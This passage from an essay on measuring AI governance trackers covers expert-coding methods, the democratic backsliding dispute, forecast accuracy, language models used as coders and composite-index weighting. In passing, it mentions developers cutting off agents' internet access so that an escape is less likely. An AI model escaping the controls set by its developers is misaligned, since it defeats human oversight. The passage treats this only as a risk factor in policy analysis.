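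A simple average of their answers would fall if the lenient rater left the project. V-Dem's model instead estimates each rater's thresholds and reliability from all of that person's ratings, and finds the values of z that fit best. It gives less weight to raters with large errors, and it gives a range of plausible values for each score, which widens when raters disagree.

The model can distinguish a strict rater from a badly governed country only if different raters score some of the same cases. V-Dem therefore has some experts rate several countries and some rate hypothetical ones. The coders for an AI tracker could all rate the same imaginary regulator, such as one that can demand documents but can't fine a company for refusing.

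Some of V-Dem's difficulties would be worse in a monthly tracker. Pemstein and colleagues note that raters often judge a long stable period as a whole and give every year in it the same score. Any mistake then repeats throughout the period. If an AI tracker's coder copies "powers not usable" from one month to the next, twelve identical entries reflect only one judgement.

Smoothing scores over time can also distort them. Pemstein and colleagues tried models that assumed each year would resemble the one before. In those models, Germany's good post-war record raised its scores for freedom from political killings during the Holocaust, although every rater had put those years in the lowest category. The same assumption could make it unclear in which month a regulator gained its powers.

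The raters also change. V-Dem's *Download the data* warns users not to compare scores from different editions, partly because experts join, leave and revise their old ratings. A tracker of AI law should therefore use the same raters for both dates wherever possible.

### The dispute over democratic backsliding

V-Dem's model assumes that each rater's standards stay the same over time. If everyone becomes stricter together, it can mistake the new standard for a real decline:

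change in average rating = real change + change in shared bias

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng argued that this might explain part of the apparent worldwide decline of democracy. Average ratings from V-Dem and Freedom House, an American research and advocacy group, had fallen modestly over the previous decade. Little and Meng looked instead at indicators that require little judgement, and found few signs of a global decline. Ruling parties had been losing elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who reached their term limits seriously tried to evade them in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. More journalists were in jail, but fewer were being murdered.

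They offered two explanations for the difference. Leaders may have turned to subtler methods that these indicators miss, or growing media coverage of threats to democracy may have made raters judge the same conduct more harshly. Treisman (2024) argues in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety* that vivid stories and heavy coverage make some possibilities come to mind more easily, which is a reason to take the second explanation seriously.

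V-Dem researchers disagreed. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, replied that elections are only one part of democracy, and that elected leaders now often weaken the press, the courts and civil society instead. They also looked for signs of a shared pessimism among their experts:

- A general gloom should lower scores almost everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022, scores clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11 and showed no clear change in more than 100.
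- Gloomy experts might also lower their old ratings. Fewer than 1.4% changed their scores on any of the relevant questions, and those who did weren't consistently more negative.
- Countries' scores should have begun to move together, yet yearly changes had become less alike.

Knutsen and colleagues also challenged the idea that "objective" data avoid judgement. In a respected election database that Little and Meng had used, two coders agreed between 58% and 98% of the time, depending on the question, averaging 83%. Factual indicators can also become less useful over time. Researchers once looked for fraud in the digits of reported vote counts, but officials who learn about the test can invent more convincing numbers. If an AI tracker counted published safety policies, developers could similarly publish policies that required very little.

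In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng pointed out that nobody had disputed their finding about elections and that none of the tests directly measured a bias that changes over time. They also asked why leaders weren't staying in power longer if they had weakened people's rights so much. That is a fair challenge, although leaders can do serious damage to courts or newspapers and still lose an election.

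A later experiment, reported in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025), came closer to testing the cause. It surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those who had coded in 2024, and 88% of them believed that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. It asked a random half of them about the world before asking about their own countries. If global pessimism affects local judgements, this group should have been more pessimistic about democracy at home.

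That group gave their own country's democracy an average of 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher means more improvement. The difference of −0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.02) could easily be chance. The same prompt, however, made experts more pessimistic about their country's restaurants, by 0.08. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep global worries out of judgements within their own field.

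The experiment is reassuring but not decisive. The interval for democracy includes an effect as large as the one for restaurants, and one survey question is a much weaker influence than years of alarming news. Most of the researchers also work on V-Dem, though they registered their analysis plan in advance. Together, the tests make a large shared bias unlikely, but a small one remains possible, and the disputed global decline is also small.

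Researchers can accept the same trend line and still disagree about what it shows. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues developed a way to estimate democracy scores from observable facts alone. Little and Meng say the resulting trend is almost identical to their own. Weitzel and colleagues interpret it as evidence of backsliding, whereas Little and Meng stress that the changes are tiny and well within the margin of error. The people running a tracker will have the same argument every month if they haven't decided in advance how large a change must be before they stop reporting "unchanged".

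Shifting standards are probably a bigger problem for AI trackers than for V-Dem. After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, coders may have begun to expect more of regulators and to rate the same legal powers as weaker. A publisher can test for this by mixing old events, with the dates removed, into each new batch. If coders called a power usable in January and unusable in December, though neither the law nor the agency had changed, their standards have changed. The test works best with obscure events, because coders will recognise famous ones.

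Publishing a factual series, such as formal decisions, fines and numbers of model evaluators, next to the experts' ratings would also help. When the two conflict, the publisher should investigate before stating whether the gap is widening or narrowing. The experts may have noticed something that the counts don't capture, such as a regulator that has quietly stopped asking difficult questions.

### Who sits on the panel

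V-Dem chooses experts for their knowledge of the subject, connection to the country, willingness to do the work and impartiality, and seeks a mix of professional backgrounds. According to V-Dem, at least three of the five experts for each country and topic should normally be citizens or permanent residents of that country. V-Dem rules out candidates with close ties to a political party, senior officials or a politically affiliated think tank. Where impartial people are hard to find, it looks for experts with differing political views.

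That second approach may suit AI better, because many people who understand frontier models work or have worked for developers, or campaign against them. Frontier Watch excludes employees of the companies it assesses, but excluding everyone with any kind of interest could leave very few experts. A publisher could instead include people with opposing interests, record those interests and report whether the direction changes when it leaves out each group in turn. If former AI company staff all say "narrowing" and campaigners all say "widening", the median mostly reflects how many of each the publisher invited.

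V-Dem keeps its experts' identities secret, partly to protect those in repressive countries and partly because governments have reasons to influence the ratings. It publishes the individual ratings without names. AI companies and regulators could also put pressure on a tracker's coders, so doing the same seems a good compromise for an AI tracker, although outsiders would have to trust the publisher about coders' conflicts of interest.

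The publisher also has an incentive to report a widening gap. "The gap is widening" makes a better headline than "unchanged for the fifth month", and a campaign group may raise more money with it. Publishing on fixed dates, including in months when nothing has changed, makes it harder for the publisher to wait for dramatic news.

### How accurate experts have been

Experts' forecasts offer another check, because they can eventually be compared with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that experts tend to underestimate progress in AI. In its 2022 tournament, AI specialists gave roughly a 9% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. People with excellent forecasting records gave it about 2%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median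 expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

Experts on democracy have made the opposite mistake. Bright Line Watch surveys political scientists about American democracy, and its *A Partial Democratic Rebound* (2026) adjusts the experts' forecasts because they have been too pessimistic in the past. Expertise therefore doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts, and the direction of the error may depend on the subject.

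When a panel judges the gap between AI and the law, an expert who expected slow progress will find each new model surprising, and may report that the gap is widening just because AI moved faster than they expected. But AI can progress faster than an expert forecast without outpacing the law. Asking experts to write down their expectations before they judge the gap would help to separate their surprise from their assessment of the gap.

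A publisher can also test its panel with questions that will have clear answers, such as whether the European Commission will fine a model provider by a given date. It can grade each forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An expert who gave a 70% chance of a fine scores 0.09 if it comes and 0.49 if it doesn't. After enough questions, the scores show which panel members anticipate regulators well. They don't show who is right about whether a disputed power is usable today, so the publisher still needs double coding.

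### Language models as coders

Language models can read far more legal texts than a small team can, and they can recode the same event whenever the coding rules change. They also have their own biases. MIT researchers, for instance, found that their model scored documents too highly for using governance vocabulary.

Weidmann, Faulborn and García (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes*, had two language models rate countries on V-Dem's indicators. The models mostly agreed with the human experts. Where they differed from the experts, one model tended to be too pessimistic and the other too generous. Combining the two reduced the problem, but nobody could have known the direction of either bias without human ratings for comparison.

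Switching from a model that rates events low to one that rates them high would make governance appear to improve even if nothing had changed. Publishers should therefore keep a fixed set of events that people have coded carefully, test each new model on it, and recode the old events with the new model before comparing months. Running one model twice doesn't count as double coding, since both runs are likely to share the same mistakes.

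High agreement between automated coders can be misleading. Wei Meng ran three programs with strict, moderate and loose rules on 353 sentences from the UNICEF guidance. Their agreement ranged from 0.93 to 1.0, where 1 is perfect. The programs followed fixed rules, though the paper proposes adding language models as coders. But across the ten requirements, the size of the gaps correlated at only 0.40 with how often three other governance texts discussed auditing and accountability on the same topics. The programs' consistency is therefore weak evidence that they measured real gaps in governance.

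Models may be more useful for gathering evidence than for making the final judgement. V-Dem's experts don't record which facts led to their scores, so the scores are hard to check. Maerz proposes a pilot in which an OpenAI model drafts background information with references for each country, year and question, and V-Dem's experts then verify it. An AI tracker could work similarly: a model would find the statute, the date and the relevant passage, and two people would decide separately whether the power is usable. The tracker should probably use models from more than one developer, because some of the events will be investigations of the company that made the model.

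## What a directional reading can and cannot show

Publishers often attach a recommendation to a directional reading. When IMD (2024) first moved its AI Safety Clock, its headline said the move highlighted the "need for robust regulation". Getting from a reading to a recommendation takes a longer argument, which usually runs like this:

1. AI capability is rising.
2. Binding authority over AI is rising more slowly.
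3. The gap between them is therefore widening.
4. Danger is therefore growing.
5. Governments should therefore extend their authority, or developers should slow down.

A tracker can at best support the argument as far as the widening gap. The claims about danger and policy need other evidence.

### From rising capability to a widening gap

The evidence that capability is rising is strong, but outsiders can't check some of the most striking figures. For example, Anthropic redacted key data behind METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes a sceptic who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. The missing data is a good reason to doubt claims that progress is accelerating.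 But the argument above depends only on capability rising, which public tests of released models show without Anthropic's figures.

It is much harder to show that authority is rising more slowly than capability, because the two have no common unit. An analyst can avoid this problem by counting the dangerous capabilities that no usable legal power covers, as long as the analyst first sets the rules for adding capabilities to the list.

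Monthly readings could mislead even if capability and authority were scored perfectly in the same unit, because new models appear every few weeks while a major legal power may arrive once in two years. Suppose capability rises by one point a month, while authority stays still for 23 months and then jumps by 24 points in the next. The gap ends where it began, but a monthly tracker would have shown "widening" 23 times and "narrowing" once. Publishers can correct for this by giving the direction over the past month, over the past year and since the tracker began.

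The argument also has to use one definition of the gap throughout, because capability minus authority can grow while capability divided by authority shrinks.

### From a widening gap to growing danger

A change in the gap shows little about danger without a threshold for how large a gap is safe. If a gap were safe only below 30 points, one that widened from 5 to 10 would still be safe, while one that narrowed from 50 to 40 would still be unsafe. Sienicki and Sienicki also stress that neither the size of the gap nor its rate of change is a probability of catastrophe.

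Danger can also change while the law stays the same. A developer that cuts off its agents' internet access during tests makes an escape less likely. If ten times as many companies give the same model access to their payment systems, the danger grows without any new capability.

Some people doubt that the danger is as great as AI companies suggest. GZERO Media's column *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* calls the argument for how AI would destroy the world vague. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI benefit when people think their models are all-powerful, because both companies are preparing to go public.

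A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, and it doesn't explain away the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Some people giving warnings have little to gain from them, such as Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the risks.

The columnist accepts that AI already helps hackers exploit weaknesses in old software, and concludes that such risks call for regulation but not bunkers. Someone can therefore reject the most extreme predictions and still want more regulation. The columnist bases that view on specific harms, not on a measurement of the gap.

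### Whether to extend the law or slow development

A new law may not reduce a growing danger, and some laws make it worse. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, for example, a tally of American AI laws would go up by one, but developers might no longer have to report incidents or submit to audits under state law.

A new law can also take staff away from more important work. Suppose an agency has 40 people testing frontier models, and a new statute requires it to review thousands of routine filings without extra money. If half the staff move to the filings, only 20 are left to test models. Compliance costs can also hurt a start-up more than they hurt Google, which leaves fewer competitors.

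Sienicki and Sienicki judge an improvement in control by whether it addresses a relevant way things could go wrong, rather than by whether it raises a total score. They apply similar reasoning to human oversight, where a reviewer needs usable evidence, enough time, the authority to intervene and a way to change the outcome. A law that requires "human oversight" without providing any of these would raise a tracker's score but protect almost nobody.

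Supporters of regulation can reply that these are arguments against badly designed laws, and that waiting has drawbacks too. Powers to obtain information are less risky than most because they help regulators find out which other rules would work. Mother Jones reports that outside evaluators such as METR currently get access only at the companies' discretion. Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access, but it could reverse that decision. A legal right of access would remove that uncertainty, although regulators would still need people who could interpret what they found.

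Slowing development raises a separate problem, because developers in other countries might not slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing AI development in both the United States and China, but acknowledged that the Chinese half would be difficult. GZERO Media reports that President Trump rejected the idea because it might forfeit America's lead. If Trump is right about China, an American slowdown could widen the governance gap instead of closing it, because the most capable models could end up beyond the reach of American law.

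Voluntary pledges face the same difficulty between companies. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Taiwan's former digital minister, Audrey Tang (2026), argues that they can't replace international cooperation because each company has to worry about being the first to stop. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support such cooperation. The success of a slowdown depends largely on whether rivals would join it, which no reading of the gap can show.

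### Five signals, three directions

The direction of authority can also depend entirely on how the publisher weights the signals. In this invented example, each of five signals has risen (+1), stayed the same (0) or fallen (−1) since the last reading.

| Signal | Change | Equal weights | Weights favouring statutes | Weights favouring enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws enacted | +1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
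| Laws in force | +1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Powers used | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Company pledges | −1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Regulator capacity | −1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Score | | 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 |

The publisher calculates each score by multiplying every change by its weight and adding the results. With weights favouring statutes, the score is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0 − 0.1 − 0.1 = +0.4. The same events therefore show authority rising, falling or standing still, depending on the weights.

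If capability rose over the same period, the gap would clearly widen under the enforcement weights, because authority fell. Under the statute weights, capability and authority both rose, so the direction of the gap would be unclear. With equal weights, a publisher might report authority as "unchanged", although four of the five signals moved.

Publishers can also disagree about the signals themselves. The Business Times opinion piece *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* says that nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for when a model warrants caution, then moved them as competition increased. That supports a −1 for company pledges. But in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work permanently inside the companies, which supports a +1. A tracker of binding authority should leave pledges out of its score. With equal weights, leaving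 them out would alone change the score from 0 to +0.25.

### What the OECD handbook advises

The standard guide to such choices, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes all weights, including equal ones, as value judgements. Equal weights can also give some developments extra influence. In the example, each law counts twice, once when a legislature enacts it and again when it takes effect.

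The handbook recommends two complementary tests. Uncertainty analysis shows how much the result varies when the publisher makes different reasonable choices, and sensitivity analysis shows which choices cause the variation. The publisher should vary the following:

- which indicators it includes
- its estimates of errors in the data
- how it fills in missing data
- how it rescales indicators to a common range
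- how it sets the weights, and their exact values
- how it combines the indicators

Even the method used to combine indicators can change the results a lot. The OECD handbook ranks 23 countries on a United Nations technology index, weighting every indicator equally. South Korea comes fifth with an ordinary average and 16th with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven scores more heavily. It comes ninth with a method that compares countries in pairs, one indicator at a time.

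An uncertainty analysis of the five signals removes one at a time and gives the other four equal weights. Removing either law signal gives a score of −0.25, removing either pledges or regulator capacity gives +0.25, and removing powers used leaves it at 0. If the publisher instead drew the weights at random, with every possible combination equally likely, half of the draws would show authority rising and half falling, because two signals rose and two fell. If regulator capacity had held steady instead of falling, 75% of the draws would show a rise.

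Sensitivity analysis can then show which choice deserves the most attention. This table combines two choices from the example. Where pledges are missing, the other weights are scaled up so they still add up to 1.

| Weights | Pledges included | Pledges left out |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring statutes | +0.40 | +0.56 |
| Favouring enforcement | −0.30 | −0.07 |

The handbook measures the influence of a choice X on a result Y as:

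S = V(E[Y | X]) ÷ V(Y)

V(Y) is the variance, or spread, of all the results, and E[Y | X] is the average result for each option. The two sets of weights have average scores of about +0.48 and −0.18, and the variance of those averages is 92% of the total variance. The decision about pledges accounts for about 8%. This publisher should therefore spend most of its effort justifying the weights.

A directional reading can pass every robustness test and still be wrong. If all five signals measured what governments had written down and none measured what they did, the tracker could show progress that existed only on paper, whatever the weights. The OECD handbook makes the more general point that robustness doesn't guarantee a sensible index, and that the main challenge is getting the underlying concept right.

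The published weights may not reflect how much each indicator matters in practice. *Ratings and Rankings*, a statistical study of composite indices, found that correlations between indicators usually prevent developers from giving each one its stated importance, whatever weights they choose. Rare events cause a related problem in a directional tracker. "Powers used" might have a weight of 0.3, but if regulators act only once a year, it will not affect most monthly readings.

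### When the hand moves only one way

A tracker that would show "widening" whatever happened provides no information, even in months when the gap really is widening. Suppose a reader thinks widening and narrowing are equally likely. A careful tracker shows "widening" in 95% of the months when the gap widens and in 20% of those when it narrows. After seeing "widening", the reader should think there is an 83% chance that it is true:

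0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 0.83

Another tracker might also be right in 95% of the months when the gap widens, but show "widening" in 90% of the months when it narrows. The same calculation then gives only 51%, so the reader learns almost nothing from a "widening" reading. The 95% figure would not reveal this problem, because it is the same for both trackers.

IMD's AI Safety Clock has only moved towards midnight, but four moves are too few to show that it is biased. ITWeb, citing Wikipedia, reports 18 forward moves and eight backward ones for the older Doomsday Clock. If each move of the AI Safety Clock were independent and as likely to be forward as the Doomsday Clock's, four forward moves in a row would happen about 23% of the time. The true chance is probably higher, because moves tend to come in runs, as the Doomsday Clock's have since 2010.

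A tracker that has only moved in one direction may also be accurate, because the gap may have kept widening. Testing it on cases where the gap should narrow would help show whether it is. IMD could publish how far its clock would have moved if, for example, the United States had given an agency the power to block unsafe models. If no plausible law would move the hand back, readers should treat the clock as a warning sign, not a measurement.

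### One verdict for countries moving apart

A global reading can hide opposite movements. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that required American developers to report on their most powerful models. In February, the first bans under the EU's AI Act took effect. Authority over AI fell in the United States and rose in the EU, while the UK gained no new power over frontier developers.

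If a tracker scores these changes as −1 for the United States, +1 for the EU and 0 for the UK, the average is 0, or "unchanged", which is true only of the UK. Weighting by population gives about +0.13, because the EU has more people than the United States. If the publisher instead gives the United States 80% of the weight because most leading developers are there, and the EU and UK 10% each, the score is −0.7.

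None of these weightings is clearly right. Weighting by where developers are based understates the EU's influence, since American companies have to follow the AI Act when they offer models in the EU. Weighting by population ignores the possibility that a model built under weak rules could cause harm everywhere. For some dangers, the least regulated country with a leading developer may matter more than any average.

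A publisher should give a reading for each jurisdiction and, if it combines them, explain how. The same applies within the United States, where states can add duties while the federal government removes them.

### Laws passed for the score

Governments sometimes try to improve their scores without improving anything else, as Levy Yeyati found with national AI strategies. They could game a tracker of binding authority in different ways. A legislature could split one AI act into three, or pass a law with no budget for enforcement. A regulator could send trivial requests for information so that its powers counted as used.

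The weights can make this worse. Under weights that favour statutes, an extra law can raise the score by as much as 0.3, while an increase in regulator capacity raises it by only 0.1. A government can therefore get up to three times as much credit for passing a symbolic law as for hiring model evaluators, even though the law is much cheaper and takes less work.

Combining the scores differently can weaken that incentive. Suppose a country scores 0.8 for its laws and 0.2 for its regulator's capacity. With a simple average, raising either score by 0.1 moves the total from 0.50 to 0.55. With a geometric mean (here, the square root of the two scores multiplied together), the same improvement in laws raises the total from 0.40 to 0.42, but the same improvement in capacity raises it to 0.49. The OECD handbook explains that a geometric mean gives countries more reason to work on their weakest areas.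 A government could still fake capacity, for example by giving existing staff new job titles.

Few ministers are likely to change a law because of today's AI trackers, so the problem may be small for now, but it would grow if a tracker became influential. One remedy is to give only provisional credit for a new law and check a year later whether it has a budget, staff and any record of use.

Publishers and campaigners can manipulate scores too. The handbook warns that people may misuse an index to support a policy they already favour, particularly if the method isn't transparent. In the five-signal example, anyone who had seen the results could choose weights that gave the answer they wanted.

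### What a reading is good for

The OECD handbook recommends treating composite indicators as a way to start a discussion. A directional reading can do that well by drawing attention to a change that people would otherwise miss. Few legislators follow every amendment to the AI Act, for instance. If an EU reading changed from "narrowing" to "undetermined" in July 2026, a legislator might look for the reason and find that the EU had postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems.

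A published reading also leads to a more useful argument than one about whether governments are "keeping up", because people have to give reasons. Someone who believes the gap is narrowing has to name the power that a regulator gained, and a critic can answer that the regulator has no staff to use it.

Dated readings also preserve judgements that people would otherwise forget or quietly revise. In August 2026, a publisher might have written that the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models outweighed the delay to the high-risk rules. If the Commission never uses those powers, readers can see that the publisher was too optimistic, and why.

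### Conditions for a useful tracker

The publisher should release its rules before it collects the data. The rules should state which events count, how much weight each one has, the comparison period, and how large a change must be before the reading is no longer "unchanged". Public rules are easier to game, but secret rules are worse because outsiders can't check the result.

A publisher should state with every reading what event would reverse it. One that reports "widening" might add: "We will report 'narrowing' if regulators gain usable powers over two more of the listed dangers and lose none." The event has to be realistic, because a promise to change the reading after a worldwide ban on advanced AI would not test it.

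The publisher also needs to be able to report "undetermined" when evidence is missing or conflicts, and to keep "unchanged" for cases where good evidence shows that little has moved. One possible rule is to report a direction only if at least 90% of plausible weightings give that direction and disputes between coders can't reverse it. The five-signal example would fail this test.

A cautious publisher could avoid ever committing to a direction by always reporting "undetermined". To prevent this, it should say what evidence would settle the question and how often it has reported "undetermined". If it can't give a direction in 10 months out of 12, it should probably publish once a year.

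Past readings should stay online in their original form, with the data and rules that produced them. When the publisher corrects a mistake or adopts new weights, it can add a recalculated series next to the old one. Readers can then tell whether the law changed or only the method.

Finally, the publisher should back-test the tracker. It could write the tracker's rules using events up to the end of 2025, then apply them to each month of 2026 with only the information that was public at the time. A tracker of EU law should show a loss in July 2026, when the high-risk rules were postponed, and a gain in August, when the Commission's enforcement powers began. If it misses either, the publisher needs to revise the rules and test them on other events, because it could otherwise keep adjusting them until they fitted 2026.

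Back-testing of this kind shows whether a tracker detects known legal changes, but not whether those changes matter. To test that, the OECD handbook suggests comparing an index with a real outcome. It compares the technology index with income per person and finds the two share about 47% of their variation. It also warns that a correlation doesn't show which one causes the other, and that the comparison is misleading if the index already includes the outcome.

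An AI tracker might be tested against how quickly regulators obtain reliable evidence after a serious incident. If its "narrowing" readings are informative, regulators should get that evidence sooner in the months after such a reading. This test could take years because there have been few serious incidents so far.
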